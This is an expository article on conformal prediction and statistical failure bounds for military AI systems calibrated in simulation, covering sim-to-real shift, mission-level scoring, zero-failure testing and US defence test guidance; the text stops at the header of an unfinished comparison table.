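# Conformal and distribution-free failure bounds for military AI calibrated in simulation

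## Conformal prediction and the assumption that simulation breaks

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching a guaranteed error rate to the output of a predictive model. A conformal image classifier, for example, returns a set of labels instead of one, and the set contains the true label with a probability the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. The method works with any model, including a neural network too complex to analyse, and needs only a modest number of labelled examples that the model did not see in training. In military work these examples often have to come from a simulator, because real images of the relevant vehicles are expensive or impossible to collect. The guarantee then holds for simulated cases, and how well it holds for real ones depends on how the two differ.

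A French radar project shows how this situation arises. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026), funded by the defence ministry, describes networks trained to distinguish ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank, in synthetic aperture radar images, which a moving aircraft or satellite assembles from many radar pulses. The team generated every training image in a simulator, using 3D models from the internet. The networks identified the vehicle correctly about 93.6% of the time on simulated test images that the team had perturbed to make them harder, and 87% of the time on MSTAR, a public collection of real airborne radar images.

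Camus and colleagues attached no guarantee to their recogniser. Suppose an engineer adds one and calibrates it on simulated images because no real ones exist for the target of interest. For each radar image, the recogniser then outputs a short list of vehicle types, with a guarantee that the list includes the correct type at least 90% of the time. Does that guarantee still hold when an operator uses the recogniser on a real image?

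Defence laboratories already have uses in mind for such numbers. *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images* (Copley, Finlay and Hiett, 2024), a talk from the UK's defence laboratory Dstl, applies the method to object detectors for surveillance, using real images, and describes it as part of the checks for releasing a model into operational use. *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, 2024) builds prediction sets for radar target recognition with only a little measured data available for training and calibration.

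### The procedure

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory of conformal prediction in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, trace the idea to earlier work that Vovk and Gammerman did with Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik between 1996 and 1999, and they credit Shafer with the name. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002 and has four steps.

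1. Hold out n labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration data.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score, a number for how badly the model's output disagrees with the truth. Larger is worse. For a classifier, a common score is one minus the probability that the network gave to the true class.
3. Choose the miscoverage level α, the permitted probability that the true answer lies outside the set. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold τ. (The brackets mean "round up".)
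4. For a new case, go through every possible answer, compute the score it would have if it were true, and output all the answers that score no higher than τ.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99+1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every vehicle type to which the network assigns a probability of at least 0.15. For a new image with 0.62 for the T-72, 0.21 for the older T-62 and less than 0.10 for every other type, the set contains the T-72 and T-62. For an easier image with 0.97 for one type, the set contains only that type.

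With too few calibration cases, the rule gives no useful answer. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey of the method for autonomous systems, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out that the threshold becomes infinite when ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ exceeds n, so the set contains every possible answer. This happens with eight or fewer cases at α = 0.1 and with 998 or fewer at α = 0.001.

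### Why the set contains the truth

The proof is short, and the problems with simulators all arise in one line of it. Let s₁, …, s₉₉ be the calibration scores and s_new the score of the true answer in the new case. s_new has a value, though nobody knows it when the system is running. By step 4, the set contains the true answer exactly when s_new ≤ τ. Since τ is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores, this happens exactly when s_new is among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores.

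Now comes the line that matters: if the 100 cases are exchangeable, s_new is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It therefore holds one of the first 90 with probability 90/100. For general n and α, the same argument gives

P(s_new ≤ τ) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ / (n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

This assumes that no two scores are equal; ties can only raise the probability. Without ties, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so the procedure does not overshoot by much. The probability that the true answer lies in the set is called coverage.

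Cases are exchangeable when reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pile, although these are not independent. Roughly speaking, if the 100 cases are exchangeable and someone shuffles them, nobody can have better than a 1 in 100 chance of picking out the new one.

Almost anyone could pick out one photograph from among 99 renderings. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues compared rendered images of a disaster-training arena with photographs of a physical copy of it. (SAR stands for search and rescue.) A logistic regression that used only the mean and spread of each image's red, green and blue values separated the two with a score of 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5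 is guessing.

Visible differences between renderings and photographs do not necessarily break the guarantee. The proof uses only the scores, so calibrating on renderings would work if the network made the same errors on them as on photographs, and the guarantee can fail if it doesn't. The proof does not depend on where the training data came from. Even a network trained entirely in simulation keeps the guarantee if it is calibrated on real images from the same source as the images it will be used on.

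Statisticians call the method "distribution-free", which can mislead in this setting. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) explains that the user need not assume the data follow a bell curve or any other parametric or smooth form, and that the result holds at any sample size. The errors may follow any distribution, but the theorem rests on the very strong assumption that this distribution is the same for the calibration cases and the new case.

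### What the 90% averages over

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee is only marginal, which means the 90% is an average over the calibration sets one might have drawn and the cases one might meet. Coverage can be lower for some kinds of target, as Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate with two groups of people. Suppose nine military targets in ten stand in the open and one in ten stands under camouflage netting. A recogniser whose prediction sets always contain the truth in the open, and never under netting, has exactly 90% coverage, so it satisfies the guarantee while failing on every camouflaged target.

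Another drawback is that the guarantee averages over calibration sets, so an unlucky draw of 99 cases gives a threshold that is too low for as long as the system uses it. Training-conditional guarantees address this by holding, with a stated confidence, for the calibration set actually drawn.

Prediction sets can also have high coverage and still be useless. One model that Argüello Ron and colleagues tested was a terrain classifier for a search-and-rescue robot. Its probabilities were so concentrated on single classes that the standard procedure, calibrated in simulation, returned every terrain class for every test image. These sets always contain the true class but don't help the robot identify the terrain, so a coverage figure means little without the average set size.

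### Scores for poses and for predicted paths

The proof places no restriction on what the score measures, so the same procedure also works for components that do more than name objects, such as those that estimate an object's pose (its position and orientation) from an image. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, use a score that Heng Yang and Marco Pavone devised for this task. A network locates 11 known points on a satellite and reports a confidence for each. Each confidence is multiplied by the distance in pixels between the predicted and true locations of that point. The image's score is the largest of the 11 products, so it is high if the network is confidently wrong about even one point.

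Running step 4 backwards from this score gives a disc around each predicted point, with radius τ divided by the confidence. All 11 true points lie inside their discs at once with probability at least 1 − α. The satellite's possible poses are those that place every point inside its disc, and the true pose is among them with the same probability. If no pose does this, the empty result is a warning that the estimate is unreliable.

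The method works the same way for a decision component. In the survey by Lindemann and colleagues, the basic score is prediction error, the distance between a model's prediction and what then happened. For example, a planner for an uncrewed ground vehicle might have to predict where an approaching vehicle will be over the next five seconds. The engineer runs 99 simulated encounters. The score for each encounter is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions during those five seconds. With α = 0.1, the threshold is again the 90th smallest score, say 6 metres.

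The planner now treats everything within 6 metres of the predicted position at each moment as possibly occupied. In a new encounter that is exchangeable with the 99, the other vehicle stays inside this moving disc for the whole five seconds with probability at least 90%. A route that keeps clear of the disc, with an allowance for the size of the two vehicles, therefore leads to a collision at most 10% of the time. The guarantee covers all five seconds together because each encounter has a single score, its largest error over the path. Counting every moment as a separate case would be a mistake, because successive moments of one encounter resemble each other far more than they resemble moments from another.

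### Two distributions instead of one

Calibration in simulation involves two distributions. The simulation distribution, P, is the source of the simulated calibration cases. Engineers largely determine it by choosing the 3D models, viewing angles and ground. When Camus and colleagues changed only the simulated ground in their training images, from perfectly flat to moderately rough bare soil, accuracy on the same real images rose from 79.4% to 86.4%. The deployment distribution, Q, is the distribution of cases the system meets in use, here in combat, and no one chooses it except perhaps the adversary.

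When P and Q differ, s_new is no longer equally likely to take each rank. Coverage in use is the probability that a score drawn under Q falls below a threshold set under P. Chenni and colleagues reason that if a network makes larger errors on real images and its confidence does not fall to match, more real scores will fall in the upper ranks and coverage will drop. On their more harshly lit real images, coverage was 66% instead of the nominal 90%. They also stress that nothing in the output shows that the guarantee has failed, because the sets keep a plausible size and shape. Coverage can also be too high. In an image-classification experiment in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025), calibration on generated images alone gave too little coverage for some classes and too much for others.

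Suppose a camera-based recogniser is used in both clear and dusty scenes. Dust appears in 20% of simulated cases and 60% of deployment cases, and nothing else differs. The recogniser's prediction sets contain the true label in 98% of clear scenes and 58% of dusty ones. Coverage under P is then 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, as promised. Under Q it is 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 58%, or about 74%.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a case is under Q than under P. Here it is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for a dusty scene and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a clear one. The ratio has no finite value for cases that the simulator never produces, which is a practical concern. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, studied the same collection of satellite images as Chenni and colleagues. The renderer that produced the synthetic images leaves out the specular highlights, hard shadows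 and saturated pixels that are common in the real photographs. If the simulator never produces images with such features, no amount of simulated data can show how the network behaves on them.

Total variation distance (TV) compresses the whole difference between P and Q into one number: the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one event. In the example the event with the largest gap is "the scene is dusty", and the distance is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The distance bears directly on coverage. "The set contains the truth" is itself an event, so its probability cannot change by more than TV when Q replaces P. This gives

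coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q).

For the dusty scenes the bound is 0.9 − 0.4 = 50%. This holds but is well below the actual 74%, because the bound covers the worst possible difference between two distributions 0.4 apart. Chenni and colleagues state the inequality for the distributions of the scores rather than of the images. This version is at least as tight, since the network can make similar errors on images that look quite different. They add that the inequality gives no guarantee at the time of use, because the real score distribution is unknown.

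The dust example is a case of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its true label stays the same. Deployment has more dusty images than simulation, but a given dusty image is equally likely to show a T-72 in both. Under covariate shift the likelihood ratio depends only on the input, so one can in principle estimate it from unlabelled images.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and true answers. Suppose the adversary sets out inflatable decoys that look exactly like T-72s to the sensor. The images may be just what the simulator produced, in the same proportions, so a comparison of inputs would find a likelihood ratio of 1 everywhere, but coverage still falls. If "decoy" is not among the recogniser's ten vehicle types, no threshold can bring the true answer into the prediction set. The ground vehicle's planner faces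 a similar problem when a driver approaches just as in the simulator but then swerves under fire instead of keeping straight on.

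## From calibration scores to an upper bound on failure probability

We assume for now that the simulator is perfect, so P equals Q and the prediction sets have the coverage they should. A safety board still cannot use the coverage figure directly, because coverage measures how often a set contains the true answer, and the board wants to know how often the system will attack the wrong vehicle, hit a pedestrian or let a missile through.

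### Acting on a prediction set

Whenever a system fails, the true answer lies either outside the prediction set or inside it. Therefore

P(failure) ≤ P(truth outside the set) + P(truth inside the set, and failure).

Conformal prediction keeps the probability that the set misses the true answer at or below α. The probability that the system fails even though the set contains the true answer is zero if the system always takes an action that would be safe for every answer in the set. Without such a rule, coverage does not limit the probability of failure. For example, a recogniser can correctly output the set "T-72 or lorry" for a lorry, but the lorry is still destroyed if the fire-control software targets every object whose set contains a T-72.

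Lindemann and colleagues give a small example of a safe rule. A robot must pass within 0.6 units of two places, with probability at least 95%, and knows their positions only from noisy sensors. The score for each calibration case is the larger of the two sensor errors. If the threshold is C, both places lie within C of their sensor readings at least 95% of the time, so the planner looks for a route that passes within 0.6 − C of each reading. Whenever the sensor errors are no larger than C, this route also passes within 0.6 of the true positions. In simulation the robot succeeded about 97 to 99% of the time, more than the required 95%, because a sensor error above C causes failure only if its direction also puts the route more than 0.6 units from the true position.

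If C exceeds 0.6, no route qualifies. The sets are still valid, but the planner cannot act on them.

The right response to an unhelpful set depends on what counts as failure. If failure means attacking the wrong vehicle, holding fire is always safe, so a recogniser that lists every type for every image will never cause a failure, but it will also be useless. In missile defence, holding fire can itself be a failure. If a set contains both "missile" and "airliner", no action is safe, and the coverage guarantee does not bound the failure probability.

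The bound also averages over every case the system processes, including those in which it does nothing. With 1,000 images and α = 0.1, about 100 prediction sets omit the true type. If the system attacks only when the set contains a single type, and this happens 200 times, all 100 of these sets could be among those 200. Half the attacks would then be mistaken, even though coverage is 90%. In general, the error rate among the cases acted on can be as high as α divided by the share of cases acted on.

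### Scoring a whole mission

Engineers can avoid reasoning about sets and actions by simulating the complete system many times and giving each run one score. To do this, they need to define success precisely, and many use signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. They write requirements by combining inequalities, such as "the distance to the nearest person is more than 5 metres", with "and", "or", "not", "always", "eventually" and "until".

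Each run has a number for each requirement, called its robustness, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if the run violates it. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) informally describes robustness as a degree of satisfaction. For an "always" requirement, robustness is the smallest margin over the period. For "eventually" it is the largest margin, and for "and" it is the smaller of the two parts' robustness values.

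For instance, an uncrewed ground vehicle might have to stay more than 5 metres from people at all times and come within 20 metres of a checkpoint in the first ten minutes. In one run it passes 7 metres from a soldier, a margin of 2, and comes within 8 metres of the checkpoint, a margin of 12. The robustness of the run is the smaller margin, 2. If the vehicle had passed 4 metres from the soldier, the robustness would have been −1.

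The nonconformity score is the robustness with its sign reversed, so larger scores are worse. The rest of the procedure is unchanged. If the threshold is negative, at least 1 − α of new runs meet the requirement. Lindemann and colleagues applied this to a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The pole had to stay within 0.2 radians of vertical and the cart within 4.5 units of its starting area for 228 time steps. With α = 0.05, the threshold was about −0.113, so with 95% probability a new run keeps a margin of at least 0.113 on both conditions. This score mostly reflects the pole's angle, because the angle's margin can never exceed 0.2, while the cart's starts near 4.5. When a requirement combines different units, the margins need some rescaling for the score to reflect every condition.

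Scoring whole runs also helps in combat settings, where other people react to what the system does. A driver may brake because the planner's vehicle has pulled out, and prediction errors from encounters without the planner then no longer apply. A simulation of the whole encounter includes this reaction, if the simulator models it correctly. The same robustness scores can also help predict a violation while a run is still under way, as in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022).

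### An average and a confidence level

Suppose a team simulates 999 missions, all of which meet the requirement, and takes the worst score as its threshold. By the ranking argument, a new mission is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks, so it scores worse than the threshold with probability 1 in 1,000. Any mission that violates the requirement must score worse than the threshold, because even the worst of the 999 met the requirement. The marginal bound on the probability of failure is therefore 0.1%.

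This figure is an average over all the sets of 999 missions the team might have simulated, including sets with failures, so it does not bound the failure probability of a system that has just passed 999 missions. A system that fails in 0.3% of missions has about a 5% chance of passing all 999, because 0.997⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. If it does pass, its failure probability is still 0.3%, three times the marginal bound.

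A training-conditional guarantee allows for this kind of luck. If the true failure probability is q, the chance of n failure-free runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 0.3% for n = 999. The team can then state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.3%. The 95% refers to the testing procedure: if the true probability were higher, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean.

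| Failure-free runs | Marginal bound | Bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.030% |
| about 3 million | 0.00003% | 0.0001% |

Lindemann and colleagues quantify this effect for conformal thresholds in general. If the scores are continuous, coverage follows a beta distribution across calibration sets. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, coverage averages 90%, but about one calibration set in twenty gives less than 85%. With 999 images, about one set in twenty gives less than roughly 88%.

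The remedy is a stricter threshold. With 999 runs, the marginal rule for 99% coverage uses the tenth-worst score. An exact binomial calculation shows that the engineer must use the fifth-worst score to have 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99%. The survey also gives a simpler correction, which raises the target level by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of runs and δ is the permitted chance of an unlucky calibration set. For 999 runs and δ = 0.05, this adds 3.9 percentage points. A target of 90% becomes 93.9%, which is workable. A target of 99% becomes more than 100%, which makes the threshold infinite, so the exact calculation is worth the extra work for rare failures.

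### Counting failures

The bound for 999 clean missions does not depend on conformal prediction. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) treat the simulator as a random number generator and count the failed runs. If k of n runs fail, their upper bound is the largest failure probability q at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of at least δ. This is the one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. For 999 runs and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is 0.30% with no failures, 0.47% with one and about 1% with five.

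In zero-failure testing, reliability engineers fix the number of runs in advance and accept the system only if none fails. For example, 299 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails in no more than 1% of runs.

Vincent and colleagues show that putting a threshold on the scores and counting failures are equivalent tests, with the same minimum number of runs. Robustness scores therefore do not lower the bound on violations, but they add information about margins. If the worst of 999 missions kept 2 metres more than the required distance, the team can say with 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of missions keep at least 2 metres more than required.

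The calculation assumes one system and one test. Vincent and colleagues point out that choosing the best of several controllers requires a correction, and the same applies when a team revises a system and retests it until it passes. If 20 versions each have a true failure probability of 0.3%, each has a 5% chance of completing 999 runs without a failure, and the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A team that plans for 20 versions can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them. Each version must then pass at a confidence level of 99.75%, and 999 clean runs support a bound of 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

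### The smallest bound that n runs can give

The conformal threshold is infinite when α is below 1/(n+1), so 999 missions cannot give a marginal bound lower than 0.1%, even if every mission met the requirement by a wide margin. At 95% confidence, the lowest possible bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A bound of one in a million at that confidence therefore requires about three million failure-free runs. If each run is a five-minute engagement, running them back to back would take about 28 years. A thousand processors running in real time could simulate them in about ten days, but no army could stage that many engagements on a test range.

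A better score does not lower this floor. A system that fails without warning in 3 out of every n runs has about a 5% chance of producing n clean runs, with scores as good as those of a system that never fails. No method based only on those runs could then distinguish the two systems. Getting below the floor requires assuming something about how the worst scores tail off, and extrapolating.

### Losses that come in degrees

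So far every case has been either a success or a failure, but some errors are worse than others. A detector that misses one vehicle in a column of twenty has done better than one that misses the whole column. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to errors that vary in severity by bounding the average loss, for example the average share of vehicles missed per image.

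The detector needs a setting, λ, that makes it report more as it rises, so that the loss can only fall. For a loss between 0 and 1, the engineer picks the smallest λ for which

(sum of the losses on the calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. With 99 images and α = 0.1, the losses may total at most 9. If each loss is 0 or 1, this permits nine misses and gives the 90th smallest score again, so ordinary conformal prediction is a special case.

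The team tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, using 1,000 for calibration and aiming to miss no more than 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%. The guarantee is marginal and also averages over images, so a detector that misses every vehicle in one image in ten, and none in the others, meets a 10% target.

Some losses, such as the share of reports that are false alarms, can go up and down as the detector reports more. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule can fail by almost any amount for such losses. Two later papers weaken the condition that the loss must fall steadily. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) accepts an excess over α of order √(log m/n), where m is the number of candidate settings. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives the guarantee from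 stability, which means roughly that leaving out one calibration case makes little difference to the chosen setting.

An earlier method avoids the condition altogether and gives a training-conditional guarantee as well. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn the choice of setting into a series of hypothesis tests:

1. List the candidate settings, for example 100 detection thresholds.
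2. For each, take as the hypothesis to be disproved that its average loss is above α, and compute a p-value: a number that is small only if the calibration losses would be surprisingly low under that hypothesis.
3. Keep the settings whose p-values are small enough, with an allowance for the number of tests. The simplest allowance divides δ by the number of settings, so with δ = 0.05 and 100 thresholds each p-value must be below 0.0005.

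With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that survives has an average loss of at most α, so the engineer may choose any of them. If the engineer can guess beforehand which settings are safest, testing them in that order at the full level δ and stopping at the first that fails is less conservative. The method can also control several losses at once, such as false alarms and missed vehicles. Sometimes no setting survives, and the detector then has no certified threshold.

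### Several components, many conditions

A targeting system might consist of a detector, a recogniser, a pose estimator and a planner, each with its own guarantee. The probability that at least one of them errs is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities. This union bound holds even if the errors are related, as they will be when smoke affects every camera. With α = 1% for each of the four components, the total is 4%. If each individual bound holds with 95% confidence, the 5% chances of being wrong also add up, so the total holds with at least 80% confidence.

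Because the component bounds are added together, keeping the total within 0.1% with ten components requires a bound of 0.01% on each. That takes at least 9,999 calibration cases per component for a marginal guarantee. Each component must also be calibrated on realistic inputs. A recogniser calibrated on centred vehicles has no guarantee for the off-centre crops that a real detector passes on. Scoring whole missions avoids both problems but gives less indication of which component to fix.

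A commander would like a failure bound for a specific target, range and light level, not just an average over missions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why no method can provide such a bound without further assumptions. When conditions vary continuously, the calibration data contain no case with exactly the same range and light. Unless we assume that similar conditions produce similar errors, we can't rule out that the model goes wrong at exactly that combination. Prediction intervals with guaranteed coverage under every individual condition must then have infinite average length.

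Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee, coverage of 1 − α within every group of cases that makes up at least a share g of the total. A method can meet it by missing the truth in at most αg of all cases, because even if every miss falls in one such group, the miss rate there is at most α. With this approach, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases requires 99.5% coverage overall, which usually means much larger sets. Their main theorem is that no distribution-free method can do essentially better.

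The difficulty comes from demanding coverage for every conceivable group. If engineers name the groups in advance, they can calibrate within each one. This protects the camouflaged tenth of targets, for which coverage could be poor even when the overall average is met. Each group then needs enough data. Five kinds of terrain, four of weather, three seasons, and targets with or without netting make 120 groups. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1% in all 120 at once, a team needs 775 failure-free runs in each group, or 93,000 in total.

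### Sampling error and simulator error

A simulator can supply 93,000 runs, and often three million. More runs improve every bound in this section by reducing sampling error, the risk that the calibration cases happen to be unrepresentative of P, but they don't change the distance between P and Q. Vincent and colleagues list as their first assumption that the simulator exactly represents the conditions of use, and add that this never quite holds in practice.

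By the inequality for total variation distance, if P and Q are 0.02 apart, the failure probability in use can be up to two percentage points higher than in simulation. With 999 clean runs, the bound for actual use is 0.3% + 2% = 2.3%. With three million clean runs, it is 2.0001%.

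## How combat conditions differ from simulated ones

The distance of 0.02 in the last example was an assumption, because nobody can measure how far simulated combat is from real combat before the fighting starts. Armed forces still use simulation because they can stage so few realistic trials. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) gives the reasons. An autonomous system may meet billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions. Live tests of even a few are expensive, and some would endanger people. Many simulations also run faster than real time, although some decision software works properly only at normal speed. No data exist on how an adversary would behave in a future war, and adversaries conceal their plans and mislead observers, so designers of the simulated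 enemy have to guess.

### What US testers ask of a simulation

The department tells testers to use simulation alongside live tests, not in place of them. They should begin with many simulation runs that take little compute, each on a single component, such as a target detector and its camera, and then check the results in a few more accurate tests. If the two disagree, they should fix the model and repeat the runs. Where practical, the simulation should run the system's actual software. To make simulations realistic, the department wants the models to include real-world data and the scenarios to vary the environment and the adversary.

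A separate instruction, DoDI 5000.61, requires every simulation that supports a Pentagon decision to be validated and accredited for a specific use. *DoDM 5000.102* (2024) adds procedures for simulations that support operational and live-fire tests. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, wants validation to follow the same statistical principles as the design of live tests and to cover the whole range of conditions for which the simulation will be accredited.

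The Department of Defense's guidance on simulation, statistical test design, AI metrics and quantified risk calls for careful statistics but not for a conformal or other distribution-free bound, and nothing it calls for amounts to a coverage guarantee. It recommends measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. It also recommends growth curves, which extrapolate past improvement to predict when a system will be good enough, but warns that most growth-curve models do not account for changes in the environment.

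The department asks testers to validate simulations by comparing the mean and variability of live and simulated results. This check is sensible, but it does not limit the distance between P and Q. Suppose a planner's prediction errors in simulation are 2 metres half the time and 4 metres the other half, so the mean is 3 metres and the standard deviation is 1 metre. Real errors would have the same mean and standard deviation if, in every 18 cases, 16 errors were 3 metres, one was 0 metres and one was 6 metres. Errors above 5 metres would then never happen in simulation but would happen in 5.6% of real cases.

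The department also advises testers to concentrate on the most informative conditions, because a test that the system is sure to pass or fail adds little evidence. This is a good way to find faults, but runs chosen this way are not a random sample from P, so a conformal threshold needs a separate batch of randomly drawn runs.

### Changes in the mix of conditions and targets

The simplest difference between simulation and combat is the mix of weather and terrain. If the simulator renders fog and mud correctly but produces them too rarely, the result is covariate shift, which can have a large effect. Project Maven, the US military's programme for finding objects in surveillance images, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, its accuracy was below 30%. Military Times took these figures from Pentagon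 data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and newer models may do better.

If a fifth of those images showed bad weather and accuracy on that fifth was 30%, a change of season that raised the bad-weather share to half would cut overall accuracy from 60% to about 49%.

The proportions of combatants, civilians and decoys can change too. This is called label shift when each kind of object still produces the same range of images. Suppose 80% of the vehicles in simulation are military, and a recogniser's prediction sets contain the correct label for 95% of military vehicles and 70% of civilian ones. Overall coverage is then 90%, but it drops to 77.5% in a town where only 30% of the vehicles are military.

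Label shift needs a different correction from covariate shift because the probability that an ambiguous image belongs to a given class changes with the class proportions. If a tenth of military vehicles and a tenth of civilian vehicles produce the same blurred outline, a vehicle with that outline is military 80% of the time in simulation and 30% of the time in the town, the same as the share of military vehicles in each setting.

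Calibrating separately for each type of object, as described earlier for camouflaged targets, solves the coverage problem. If every type has 90% coverage, so does any mixture of them, so the engineer does not need to know the mixture. The usual difficulty is that rare types have few calibration cases. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) addresses this by weighting each calibration case by its label, and guarantees a chosen weighted average of the coverage for each type. Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty in simulation by producing more images of the rare types.

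Coverage for each type still does not control what share of attacks are mistaken. A system might attack 90% of the military vehicles it sees and 5% of the civilian ones. When 80% of vehicles are military, 1.4% of its attacks hit civilian vehicles. That share rises to 11.5% when 30% of vehicles are military, and to 51% when 5% are.

### Missing physics, disguise and unsimulated cases

A renderer that leaves out part of the sensor's physics changes what a vehicle looks like. If a radar simulator ignores waves that bounce between a tank's hull and turret, a real T-62 might produce a pattern that only the T-72 produces in simulation. This is concept shift, because the same image has a different correct label in reality than in simulation. An enemy can cause the same shift deliberately by hiding a tank under a lorry-shaped cover, which produces an image that always meant "lorry" in the simulator.

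As with the inflatable decoys described earlier, reweighting simulated images by how often they appear in combat cannot correct this. Unlabelled combat images do not reveal it either, so someone has to find out what the object really was.

Other combat cases never occur in the simulator. The Department of Defense gives the example of a GPS-reliant surveillance aircraft that was designed for a low-intensity conflict but is then needed in a war where GPS is unavailable. If no simulated run included the loss of GPS, there are no simulated cases to reweight. The total variation inequality still applies. If GPS fails in 3% of missions and the others match the simulation, the total variation distance is 0.03 and coverage falls by at most three percentage points. But that limit applies to average coverage across all missions, and coverage could be zero in the 3% without GPS.

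*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a report in Defense One, describes a 2021 US Air Force test of an experimental program that looked for missiles. The program performed well until the sensor and viewing angle changed. It was then right about 25% of the time while rating its confidence at 90%. The report relies on the account of a general, Daniel Simpson, and not on a published experiment.

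Prediction sets built on such confidences would not have helped much. If a network assigns 90% confidence to a wrong type, the correct type gets at most 10%, so the correct type's score is at least 0.9. With the 0.85 threshold from the earlier radar example, the set would exclude the correct type in every such case.

### Failures that come together

Even if simulation matches combat case by case, real engagements are not independent. Those in one sortie share the weather, the sensor and often the opponent, and a whole fleet may run the same software version. A system that fails in every engagement of one sortie in twenty, and never in the others, has a 5% failure probability per engagement. But a test of 299 engagements in a single sortie has a 95% chance of showing no failures, and the formula for independent runs would then give a bound of 1%.

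The remedy is to give each sortie one score, as with successive moments of one encounter, so those 299 engagements count as a single case. Simulated sorties can help if the simulator draws the weather, opponent and equipment faults separately for each one. A software fault is different because every sortie shares it. Testing can reveal the fault, but each software update may change the scores and so calls for new calibration.

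Images from one place also tend to resemble each other. Argüello Ron and colleagues tested their terrain classifier on about 19,500 patches cut from 52 renderings and 72 photographs. Accuracy was 2.3 percentage points lower on patches from photographs. Treating the patches as independent gave a 95% interval of 0.9 to 3.7 points for this drop. Allowing for similarity between patches from the same image made the interval about three times as wide, and it then included zero. The patches provided about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent patches would have.

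The real radar images in MSTAR have a similar weakness. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) describes backgrounds so strongly correlated that recognisers can score well even when the target is absent from the image. A threshold calibrated on these images may therefore depend on the ground where the vehicles stood, and real data from one test site can be a poor guide to another.

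### Opponents who choose the conditions

So far Q has been unknown but fixed, but an opponent who has watched the system can choose Q. In the earlier dust example, an opponent who discovers that the recogniser does worse in dust will move only in dust, and coverage falls to 58%. If the engineers recalibrate for dust, the opponent looks for another weakness. Weights based on last month's engagements may then reflect tactics the opponent has dropped.

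A shift budget, an assumed upper limit on the distance between P and Q, can still give a guarantee. The total variation inequality holds for every distribution within the limit, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the threshold. But the limit may have to be very large. If 20% of simulated scenes contain dust, an opponent who moves only in dust creates a distance of 0.8, which reduces a 90% guarantee to 10%.

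Engineers can also include attacks in the calibration data. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests this with adversarial perturbations, which are input changes designed to mislead the model. Coverage under attack changed steadily with the strength of the attacks in the calibration data, and a suitable strength kept coverage close to the target over a range of later attacks. This result is only partly reassuring about combat, because decoys and ambushes have no single adjustable strength. Online methods, which adjust the threshold in response to observed errors, can adapt to a change of tactics, but only after the system has made some mistakes.

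### Which remedies could help

The table below compares four possible remedies. "More runs" means more output from the same simulator unless noted otherwise. "Reweighting" means counting simulated cases more heavily if they are more common in combat than in simulation.

| Difference | Assumption it breaks | More runs | Reweighting | Shift budget | Real data |
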